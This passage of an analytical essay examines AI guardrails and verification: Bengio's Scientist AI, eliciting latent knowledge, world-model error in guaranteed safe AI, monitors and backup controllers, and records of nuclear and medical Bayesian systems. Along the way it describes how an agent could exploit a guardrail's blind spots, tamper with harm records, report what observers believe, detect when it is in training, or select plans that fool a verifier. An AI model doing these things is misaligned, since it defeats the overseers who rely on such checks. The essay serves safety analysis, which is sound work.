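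These exclusions matter a great deal for the planned first use. A guardrail for Claude or Gemini would have to judge actions proposed by a capable agent, which might phrase or arrange them so that the Predictor underestimated the harm. Even if the Predictor had no goals, the agent could search for its blind spots. The safety case gives reasons, such as the labelling of instructions as claims, to expect some resistance to these attacks, but its theorem doesn't cover them.

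*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay, argues that Bengio and colleagues haven't thought through what would happen if their proposal succeeded, and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This could happen for commercial reasons, because an excellent predictor would be a valuable part of an agent. A program could use it to find which of a thousand actions would make the most money, then take that action. Bengio and colleagues want such programs to have explicit goals that people can audit, which would be better than goals hidden in a neural network. But an explicit goal can still be bad, and they leave the safety of these agents to future work.

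The essay also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 safety case largely avoids this objection because its Predictor models the effects of its own answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out what happened, but its trainers judged its answers by what they could see. It may therefore have learned to report what someone watching the camera would believe rather than what actually happened. These two ways of answering agree whenever people can tell what is going on, so training examples that people can check don't distinguish them.

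A similar problem affects the 2024 guardrail. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, both make the same predictions, so the data can't change their relative probabilities. If someone tampers with the records, the theory about recorded harm predicts the false records better, so the evidence starts to favour it over the true one.

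Their partial solution is to make α small enough that the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail could then block the first attempt. This is an advantage of using the most pessimistic theory that a guardrail based on averages doesn't automatically have.

Scientist AI is supposed to help in a different way, by using the Predictor's two kinds of statement to let people ask separately what an expert would say about the diamond and whether the diamond is in the vault. Current language models may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary of Bengio's view. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the Explainer's statements contribute to the answer. Training would penalise an explanation that looked plausible but didn't support the conclusion,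 because it would make the probabilities inconsistent.

For most claims, the data contain no factual record of whether the claim is true, so the Predictor has to learn what "the diamond is in the vault" means from how the statement fits with everything else. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because that meaning explains the most data most simply. If the statement instead meant "people will think the diamond is in the vault", it would fit badly with physical measurements, such as the weight on the shelf. This seems plausible where measurements are plentiful, but much less so for questions people cannot check independently, which are the ones where they most need the AI's knowledge.

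Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem, since the network may contain beliefs that it can't put into words. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because a network that used hidden knowledge to cause harm would still have to make a coordinated set of wrong predictions. But that argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

### How explicit Scientist AI is

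The safety case describes an ideal system that assigns a probability to every possible causal model, each written as a program. This would be an explicit probabilistic world model, but nobody will ever write the programs out. LawZero instead plans to build a neural network trained to give the answers the ideal system would give.

People could read the statements the Explainer suggests and the probability of each one. In the power-line example, an engineer who thinks the chance of a gale is 40%, not 20%, can put in the new figure and get 0.4 × 1.6% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.7% without understanding the network. For a single answer, this is close to what a Bayesian network offers.

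The correction applies only to that answer, though. In a Bayesian network, changing one entry changes every conclusion that depends on it. The Predictor has no such entry to change, so its next answer about the storm would use 20% again unless the engineer added the new information to the question. A lasting correction would require changing the data and retraining. An auditor also can't search the whole model for a missing cause, because the only way to examine it is to ask it questions.

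The same limits apply to verification. Anyone can check the sum that produced 0.4%, but no table or record shows where the 1.6% came from. No one can check the bound on dangerous Predictors either, because it has no numerical value yet.

### Evidence so far

As of November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor. The one experiment it described tested whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which developers have used during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell when it is in training, which could make tests of its honesty less reliable.

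*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is supposed to produce. For example, a model might see a news source's track record and estimate how likely a report is to be true. In separate conversations, it would estimate how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful or careless. The first estimate should equal the average of the estimates for a careful and a careless source, weighted by how likely the source is to be each.

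Potash tested seven models on 1,590 prompts each. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the averages by a mean of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The other five models were less consistent, especially when a claim combined several smaller claims and the evidence was in words. On those questions, the typical gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to giving 50% by one route and 69% by the other. Rewording the questions didn't remove the inconsistency in Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4-Pro.

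In every model, answers with large consistency gaps were further from the truth, typically by a factor of two to five. A guardrail could therefore withhold judgement when its own consistency gap is large, even if no one knows the right answer. This gives some support to LawZero's design, although the best ordinary models have much of this consistency without special training.

But consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average distance from the truth was about four times its average inconsistency. Potash also used only questions whose true answers were between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show whether any of these models can consistently estimate a risk of one in a thousand.

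## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong

The guardrail that keeps every plausible theory works only if the true theory is among them. Every other guarantee discussed so far has a similar condition, because each is about a model, and someone has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI consider this its central weakness.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating every software failure would therefore cut the failure rate only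 from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson argues that a guarantee about the physical world needs a complete set of rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves and complete data on its starting conditions, and that nobody has either. To predict precisely how a new virus will affect people, Dickson says, you would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group managed to simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. As for the data, when Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

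Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that with a proof relative to a world model, you still have to show that the model is accurate, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time listing the threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

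Both are right that the proof can't show that the model is correct, but moving the problem can help if that makes it easier to handle. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA synthesis machine's products safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal to require such proofs, replied in the discussion under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that he had something simpler in mind. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. The biology is still just as hard, but the board can leave out any sequence it is unsure about.

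### How much assurance is left

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance of model error per step | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
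|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If the proof only bounds a risk, the risk from model error adds to it. In the battery example, the limit was 10 in 10,000 and the approved sale had a risk of at most 6 in 10,000. If any model error could cause a blackout, the sale is sure to stay within the limit only if the chance that the model is wrong tonight is at most 4 in 10,000. Even if only one error in ten would cause a blackout, the engineers need to be at least 99.6% sure of their model of storms, repair crews and electricity use.

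The formula can be too pessimistic, because it treats each step as an independent chance of error. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the engineers have misread the battery's capacity, and no other way for the model to be wrong. The model is then wrong at every step or at none, so the assurance is still 99.9% after 1,000 steps.

It is harder to find out what ε is. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, the engineers would need to observe about 3 million steps without an error, as with the simulated evenings. At one step an hour, that would take about 340 years. The result would also apply only to steps like those they observed, and an AI may choose different ones.

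### Models that are loose but sound

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Computer scientists call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A safety guarantee needs only soundness. This also partly answers Dickson's point about starting conditions, because a range for each starting value may be enough.

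Ammann applies this to Dickson's virus. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and simulate a tiny patch of cell membrane, rather than a whole body, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. A synthesis machine would then reject any sequence that might let a virus in, including some useful gene therapies.

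This calculation would be beyond current science, but it is far smaller than Dickson's and shows that a guarantee doesn't always require a full simulation. However, it covers only one route to harm. Someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, as Dickson points out, or use it to make a toxin. Allowing a range of values for a quantity, such as the town's electricity use, protects against errors in that quantity but not against dangers the model leaves out, such as a battery fire.

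Ranges can also grow until they are useless. If the uncertainty in a weather forecast doubles every day, an error of 0.1 degrees becomes nearly 13 degrees after a week. Ammann accepts that the approach is best suited to areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do.

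Hatfield-Dodds replied in the same discussion that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to current or near-future AI's need for rigorous guarantees to argue that it is important. He doesn't believe that anyone can build models that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, and he reasonably asks for a demonstration, which the published accounts of ARIA's supply-chain project don't yet provide. But his complaint has less force against Ammann, who doesn't claim that the approach suits every use of AI.

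### What Bayesian updating does when every theory is false

Evidence usually corrects a bad model through Bayesian updating if one of the candidate models is true. Under what statisticians call misspecification, where none of the candidates is true, updating can assign more and more probability to a false model.

Updating multiplies each candidate model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The weights therefore only compare the candidates with each other, and they add up to one even if every candidate is badly wrong.

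Suppose a machine fails in 3% of its runs, but the engineers have considered only two theories, one with a failure rate of 1% and the other with a rate of 10%. The theories start with equal weight. After 1,000 runs and 30 failures, the weight of the 1% theory divided by that of the 10% theory is

(0.01 / 0.10)³⁰ × (0.99 / 0.90)⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 14 billion

The system is now almost certain that the failure rate is 1%, when it is really three times as high.

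This can make a Bayesian guardrail less safe as it learns. At the start it keeps both theories and uses the more pessimistic one, so its bound of 10% is valid. After 300 runs and nine failures, the 1% theory is about 1,100 times as probable as the other. With α = 0.009, the guardrail drops the 10% theory and its bound falls to 1%, which is too low. The theorem behind the guardrail applies only when the true theory is on the list, so this result doesn't contradict it.

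In general, with enough independent observations, nearly all the weight goes to the candidate with the lowest value of

D = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

where p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, q(x) is the probability that the candidate gives it, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. D is 0.013 for the 1% theory and 0.037 for the 10% theory.

Because D is an average, rare disasters barely affect it. Suppose an explosion has a one in 100,000 chance, and a candidate assigns it one in 10 million. This error raises the candidate's D by less than predicting 50% for an everyday event that happens 51% of the time. So a candidate that is slightly better at predicting ordinary events can have a lower D than one that is much better at predicting explosions.

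Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by checking whether the winning theory fits the data at all. Under the 1% theory, 1,000 runs should produce about 10 failures, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. Updating doesn't include this check, so someone has to add it. The check can't reveal a mistake about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### Why an AI that searches will find the model's errors

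Many errors in a model are harmless because nobody acts on them. That changes when an AI searches many plans for the best one that passes the check.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for running a factory. 900 are dangerous but very profitable because they cut corners, and 100 are safe but less profitable. The verifier approves all the safe plans and, because of errors in the world model, 1% of the dangerous ones. That makes 109 approved plans, of which nine are dangerous. A manager who picks an approved plan at random has about an 8% chance of choosing a dangerous one, but an AI that picks the most profitable approved plan is certain to choose a dangerous one.

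An AI can select one of the nine plans just because it searches well, even if it intends no harm and doesn't know that the model is wrong. An AI that looked at only ten random plans would come across one of the nine about 9% of the time, whereas an AI that looked at every plan would always find one. So ε depends on how plans are chosen as well as on the model. The error rate may be much lower on plans that people would ordinarily try than on plans that a capable AI selects.

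Wang and colleagues report the same problem in learned world models. Planners tend to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, especially where it has little data. One remedy, MOPO, penalises plans when the model is uncertain about them. But a model can be overconfident where it knows least, and researchers developing another method found settings in which the uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to help. A model whose confidence is right on average can also be overconfident about the particular plans the planner picks. Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen using that model.

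Attackers can also plant errors. In one study that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers added a rider to videos in a driving model's training data but left the rider out of the footage that followed. The model learned to drop a clearly visible rider from its predictions.

Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating a fixed set of plans in both the world model and an independent simulator. Developers could then count how many dangerous plans the model ranks among the best. This is a better test than average accuracy because it targets the errors that a planner would exploit. But the world model and the simulator may make the same errors, and no fixed set of plans will include everything a more capable AI might think of.

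An explicit model has an advantage here because a certificate shows which assumptions a plan relies on. If the AI's chosen plan works only because the model assumes repairs never take more than an hour, an engineer can see that assumption and question it. Engineers should be especially suspicious of assumptions that make an unusually profitable plan possible.

### Monitors, backup controllers and short guarantees

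If some errors will get through, the system needs to detect them during use. Ammann suggests black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If it can't prove this, the backup takes over immediately. The system can therefore run for years on proofs that each cover only a few steps.

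It makes sense to have both a guarantee and a monitor, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether the model still seems right. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if you believed you had a guarantee, which is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee".

The evidence that monitors work is limited. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor compared a world model's predictions with what happened. It detected changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The experiment didn't show that the quadcopter could recover in time, which requires the alarm to come while the backup can still help.

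An alarm can also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the environment has changed, a sensor reading is out of date, or the system never carried out the command. A monitor that relies on the same faulty camera as the controller may raise no alarm. The proof that the backup can rescue the system also depends on a model. If a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the main controller will drive too fast and the backup will start braking too late.

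Shorter guarantees have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. But 100 guarantees of ten steps each still cover 1,000 steps. If ε is 0.1%, the chance of completing them without a model error is still 37%. Renewal helps only if people or monitors find errors between approvals. If they caught nine out of ten errors before any harm resulted, the effective error rate would be 0.01%, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps without an uncaught error would rise to 90%.

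Guarantees that cover only a short period can also miss slow harms. An AI might wear out the town's battery a little each night and pass every nightly check, until the battery can no longer power the town through a storm.

### Is it enough to make the assumptions explicit?

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a strong argument against relying on testing alone. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, its future accident rate is probably low, but only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the assumption that they won't might never appear in a test report.

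They also argue that if nobody can build an accurate enough world model, then presumably nobody can ensure by any method that the AI meets the specification. This conclusion is too strong, because some precautions work without detailed predictions. A fuse prevents certain fires without a model of how people use their appliances. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences doesn't need a model of the human body to limit what a machine can make.

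They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But a model can be good enough for planning without being good enough for verification, as with the game-playing system PoE-World. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read.

How much explicit assumptions help depends on what people can notice. An engineer can read the model's figure for slow repairs and dispute it, but if the model leaves out battery fires, the engineer has to think of them independently.

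### The record of nuclear risk assessment

Dalrymple and colleagues cite other safety-critical industries as a precedent, because developers there have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures so that regulators can challenge them. The nuclear industry has systematically assessed risk this way since 1975. Analysts list the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and calculate how often such damage will occur.

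In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) compares the results with experience. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of 15,247 years, and eight had suffered core damage.

| | Core damage per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Prediction for Rosatom's VVER | 1 in 10 million |
| Prediction for Westinghouse's AP1000 | 5.1 in 10 million |
| Prediction for Areva's EPR | 7.1 in 10 million |
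| Observed, all commercial reactors | 5.2 in 10,000 |
| Observed, with Fukushima's three accidents counted as one | 3.9 in 10,000 |

Even at the highest of the predicted rates, the expected number of accidents in that time would be about 0.01.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the predictions are for newer designs and no AP1000 or EPR was operating by 2012. Raju replies that even if safety had improved exponentially over time, the record would be almost impossible to reconcile with the predictions. That makes the predictions hard to believe, though one new design could still be much safer than its predecessors. Confirming the EPR's figure from experience would take about 4 million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

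The gap is much smaller for less ambitious figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants the calculated rate of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the observed rate is about five times that target.

One likely reason for overconfident predictions is the assumption that failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion, but the tsunami disabled 12 at once. Raju also notes that scientists have only a crude idea of how often extreme earthquakes and tsunamis happen, which makes the calculations much less precise than they appear.

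Analysts knew that their lists of accidents might be incomplete. In 2000, the NRC's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* acknowledged that completeness "remains an issue", but judged it unlikely that analysts had missed any major source of risk, because so many people had used the method. That is a reason to expect the lists to be good, but it provides little evidence about whether the probabilities attached to them are right.

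Other researchers' accident rates differ from Raju's, but they don't support the predictions either. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, about half of Raju's rate, and find little or no sign that the industry has learned from its accidents. Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich analyzed more than 200 nuclear accidents of all kinds and found that accidents had become much less frequent, but that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were still more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

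Specialists who use these models don't necessarily defend the absolute numbers. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), one of whom worked at a nuclear plant, say that the method has defects, notably when used to quantify overall risk, and recommend combining it with statistics from experience. *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"*, a letter defending an early estimate, likewise says the work's merit lies less in its numbers than in making analysts treat expert judgement quantitatively.

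A model that gets the overall risk wrong can still be good for comparing options. If the town's power line is twice as likely to fail as the engineers think, the risks of the larger and smaller battery sales both double, and the smaller sale is still safer. But a guardrail compares a risk with a fixed limit, so it depends on the absolute number, and the nuclear record is weakest on absolute numbers.

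### Putting a number on confidence in a safety argument

When engineers can't measure ε from experience, they might try to calculate it from the safety argument. Researchers have proposed several methods, some of which use Bayesian networks. Typically, people state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, and the method calculates how confident they should be in the conclusion.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed these proposals in 2017. They found that supporters usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible and rarely tested their method in an experiment or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway then showed that the methods could give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to put into service.

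Overall confidence in a safety argument can depend heavily on how a method combines confidence in its parts. Suppose the argument covers 20 hazards, and engineers are 99% confident that they have dealt with each one. Averaging these figures gives 99%. Multiplying them, which is correct if the hazards are independent and any one of them could cause a disaster, gives 82%. If the engineers are instead certain about 19 of the hazards and have done nothing about the last, averaging gives 95%, even though the system is unsafe. Neither method allows for a 21st hazard that nobody has thought of.

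## How medical Bayesian systems performed in use

Doctors have tested Bayesian programs on real patients since the early 1970s. Pathfinder's developers mainly compared it with the expert who had supplied its probabilities. Three other systems got further into everyday care: a Leeds program for abdominal pain, a network for choosing antibiotics, and Babylon Health's symptom checker.

### The Leeds abdominal pain system

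Sudden abdominal pain may mean appendicitis, which needs an operation, or something that will pass without treatment. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds wrote a program that took a patient's symptoms and calculated the probabilities of seven conditions, including "non-specific abdominal pain", for which doctors find no cause. Like the simple version of Pathfinder, the program treated symptoms as independent once the disease was known. Drawn as a Bayesian network, it would have an arrow from the disease to each symptom and no other arrows.

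The team calculated the probabilities from counts in patient records. They also tried using clinicians' estimates, which would have avoided the need for a large survey, but the program did significantly worse with those estimates, Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. One possible reason is that clinicians' errors can all be in the same direction, unlike the random errors that Henrion and colleagues tested.

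In 1971 the team ran the program alongside the surgeons at Leeds General Infirmary, without showing them its output. Over 11 months the surgeons admitted 304 patients with abdominal pain. The program used the findings recorded by the registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) who first saw each patient. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Following the program would have meant six unnecessary operations and no delay for anyone with appendicitis. The surgeons performed more than 20 unnecessary operations and made six patients with appendicitis wait over eight hours.

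The program failed in 25 cases. Better probabilities would not have helped in ten of them, because eight patients had a disease that wasn't on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and in the other two cases the doctors couldn't agree on the findings.

#### Eight hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports on the system's use in eight hospitals by more than 250 doctors, most of them junior. The study compared 4,075 patients seen before the system was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards.

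| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendix had burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Errors that delayed urgent surgery or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these changes except the fall in deaths were statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the first row came from doctors leaving fewer patients without a diagnosis (2%, down from 14%), because the researchers counted "no diagnosis" as an error.

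The program itself was much less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its top diagnosis was right in 68% of the 5,739 cases where someone ran it and the outcome was known. The clinical findings it used now came from less experienced doctors, at hospitals with different patients.

The computer accounted for only part of the doctors' improvement. Doctors also filled in a structured form, which made them ask every patient the same questions, and some got regular feedback on how often they were right. At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups that received different combinations of these aids. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and a computer. Every hospital where doctors had all three averaged at least 68%. The form therefore added 11 percentage points and the computer about 8 more. In a statistical analysis, the two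 contributions were also similar in size.

*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reported on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right 48% to 59% of the time, an amended version 56% to 62%, and clinicians 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Sutton's review from the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, credited much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback, and criticised earlier studies for poor design and selective reporting.

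Sutton was right about the forms, but a program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help if it is sometimes right when the doctor is wrong. Testing whether it helps requires comparing doctors who have the program with doctors who don't. The groups in Adams and colleagues' study come closest to that comparison, and their results suggest that the computer contributed to the total gain, though probably less than half of it.

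#### Why hospitals stopped using it

In Adams and colleagues' survey, 94% of the doctors who replied wanted the system to be more widely available. But when seven health districts in north-west England tried it in 1987, only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved and found three main obstacles: consultants didn't support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there weren't enough clerical staff.

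It was also slow. Hasman says the desktop version took a clinician five minutes per patient, which adds up to more than an hour a day for someone who sees 15 to 20 patients. Doctors also may not think they need the help. In a study of a different program, for treating fractures, junior doctors were over 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% were correct.

#### Finding and fixing errors

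The Leeds team used the model's explicit vocabulary to find mistakes. They had several clinicians record the same items, dropped those the clinicians understood differently, and carefully defined the rest. The problem came back when the program was moved to other places, where doctors understood the terms differently. Hasman warns that this could make the program dangerous. Reading the probability table wouldn't reveal the problem, because the entry for "tenderness in appendicitis" looks the same whatever a doctor means by tenderness.

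The eight patients' diseases weren't on the program's list, but according to Hasman, widening the program to cover gynaecological disorders and other conditions made it perform worse. De Dombal concluded that each system should cover only one clinical problem. A doctor then has to decide which patients the program is suitable for. An AI system acting without a doctor would need another way to recognise cases its model doesn't cover.

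### TREAT and the choice of antibiotics

Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic for a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. TREAT, a causal Bayesian network developed in Denmark and Israel, recommends one. It estimates which bacteria are probably responsible and how likely each antibiotic is to work against them, then weighs the gain in survival and the shorter hospital stay against the drug's price, its side effects, and the resistance that using it encourages. Of the three systems, TREAT is the most like an AI that chooses actions.

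Zalounina, Andreassen and colleagues describe the TREAT network in *Transferability modelling in the TREAT decision support system*. It has a module for each part of the body that can become infected. The urinary tract module contains 13 possible bacteria and other pathogens. Every module connects to a variable for sepsis, the body's reaction to the infection, which affects temperature and other signs. The developers also wanted the network to weigh costs and benefits, but it was already too complex to compute, so a separate program does this.

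#### Moving between countries

An earlier system from the same Israeli hospital used an ordinary statistical formula. It outperformed doctors there, but its performance dropped at a second hospital. Its developers attributed the drop to local differences in which bacteria are common and which drugs they resist.

TREAT's developers kept the same arrows at every hospital and sorted the probabilities into two groups. The larger group describes how infection affects the body, such as how often severe sepsis causes a high fever, and the developers assumed that these numbers are the same in every country. The smaller group describes local conditions. To move TREAT between hospitals in Denmark, Israel, Germany and Italy, they changed only the local numbers. They couldn't have done this with a formula whose coefficients mix the two kinds of knowledge.

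The local numbers were still hard to get. TREAT covers 156 pathogens, and a hospital may have tested some of them against a given antibiotic only a few times, or never. The developers filled the gaps by combining local tests with prior estimates, similar to how Nafar and colleagues combined records with a language model's estimates.

Doctors in Freiburg and Rome started from the Israeli hospital's figures and replaced those that didn't fit. Zalounina and colleagues wrote that collecting data on which bacteria cause which infections was complicated and slow. A hospital has the full data only if its electronic records link diagnoses to laboratory results. The local figures also go out of date as resistance spreads, so even a hospital that already uses TREAT has to recalibrate it.

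#### The trial

At Aalborg Hospital in Denmark, researchers compared TREAT's recommendations with what doctors had prescribed. TREAT's choice would have worked against the infection in 89% of cases, while the doctors' choice worked in 61%. Because the comparison used old records, it couldn't show whether doctors would take TREAT's advice.

Mical Paul and colleagues did test this in a randomised trial published in 2006. They assigned whole wards, at the hospitals in Israel, Germany and Italy, either to use TREAT or to carry on as usual. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Bayesian networks for sepsis, gives the number of patients as 2,326. In the wards with TREAT, 73% received an appropriate first antibiotic, compared with 64% in the others. Patients in the TREAT wards also had shorter stays and cheaper antibiotics.

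This trial is much better evidence than a before-and-after study. But patients on the same ward share doctors, so its 2,326 patients provide less information than they would if researchers had randomised them individually. When doctors followed one of TREAT's top three recommendations, 85% of treatments were appropriate. That figure is less trustworthy than the 73%, because doctors may have followed the advice mostly in straightforward cases. The trial was also too small to show whether TREAT prevented deaths within a month, as Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013) acknowledge in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*.

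#### What happened afterwards

Two Israeli hospitals installed TREAT for regular use, one in 2015 and the other in 2017. *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* (Leibovici, Paul and colleagues) compared 1,735 patients from before the installation with 5,930 from after it at the first hospital, and 492 with 302 at the second. The rate of appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51%, the death rate fell by 12%, and doctors used fewer of the broad-spectrum drugs that encourage resistance.

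These figures come from TREAT's own developers, and other things may have changed at the hospitals in the meantime. The developers also reported, with no reason to exaggerate, that doctors used the system less and less until they had almost stopped, and that the hospitals discontinued it. Leibovici and colleagues say it needed to be part of the electronic patient record, so that doctors could enter data once and prescribe from the same screen. Doctors also wanted answers that felt instant and help with doses.

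None of those complaints is about the network's probabilities. They were also predictable, because de Dombal's system had fallen out of favour for similar reasons about 30 years earlier.

TREAT's explicit structure helped its developers correct it. The local probabilities are one example, and another is how it handled patients who were close to death from something other than the infection. TREAT valued antibiotics partly for the survival they offer, but they offer these patients little and still breed resistance. Researchers on a project described by the Israel National Institute for Health Policy Research built a score for the risk of dying within 30 days from other causes, and used it to scale down the survival benefit in TREAT's calculation. They could change this assumption without touching the rest of the model. People could also debate whether to change it, since it affects how hard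 doctors try to save someone. In a neural network trained on past prescriptions, the same judgement would not be visible.

### Babylon Health

Babylon was a London company that offered video appointments with doctors and, from 2017, a practice called GP at Hand within Britain's National Health Service. Its app had a chatbot that asked about symptoms, suggested possible causes and told people how urgently to seek care. The company's later diagnostic system used a Bayesian network with risk factors such as smoking at the top, diseases below them and symptoms at the bottom. Its arrows ran from smoking to heart attack, which is the correct causal direction, whereas QMR-DT's ran from heart attack to smoking.

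#### The comparison with doctors

The company first tested an earlier tool. *Sorting out symptoms* (2016) reports that the tool gave safe advice in all 102 mock consultations. But a tool that gave unsafe advice to one patient in 35 would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result.

*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018) compared the newer system with seven doctors on written cases that other doctors acted out. Three GPs separately decided which levels of urgency were acceptable for each case. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the GP judging it thought necessary. Averaging the doctors' published scores gives the following figures.

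| GP who judged the advice | Babylon's advice was safe | Doctors' advice was safe | Doctors' advice, leaving out Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Second | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Third | 90% | 87% | 89% |

On these numbers, the company's system was safer than doctors on average, as it claimed. However, the lead is small, and in the first GP's ratings it disappears if you leave out one doctor who did badly. Two of the seven doctors scored higher than the system with every GP. The score also favours caution, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would be rated 100% safe. Two of the three GPs judged that Babylon's advice was at the right level of urgency less often than the doctors' was. The safety score depended more on which GP was judging than on whether the advice came from the doctors or Babylon, since one GP rated Babylon's advice 90% safe and another rated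 the same advice 81% safe.

The company also tested the system on 15 questions from the exam that British GPs must pass. The right condition was among the system's top three suggestions for 13 of them. This is an easier standard than giving a single answer, and the system received all the relevant facts, which a real patient might not mention.

Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticised the study in *The Lancet* in 2018. They pointed out that doctors had entered the symptoms, although the product was for the public, and that the study had few participants and no tests of statistical significance. They concluded that the study wasn't convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse. They wanted tests with real patients, like those required for drugs. Their criticism was fair, and it applies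 to most symptom checkers of the time.

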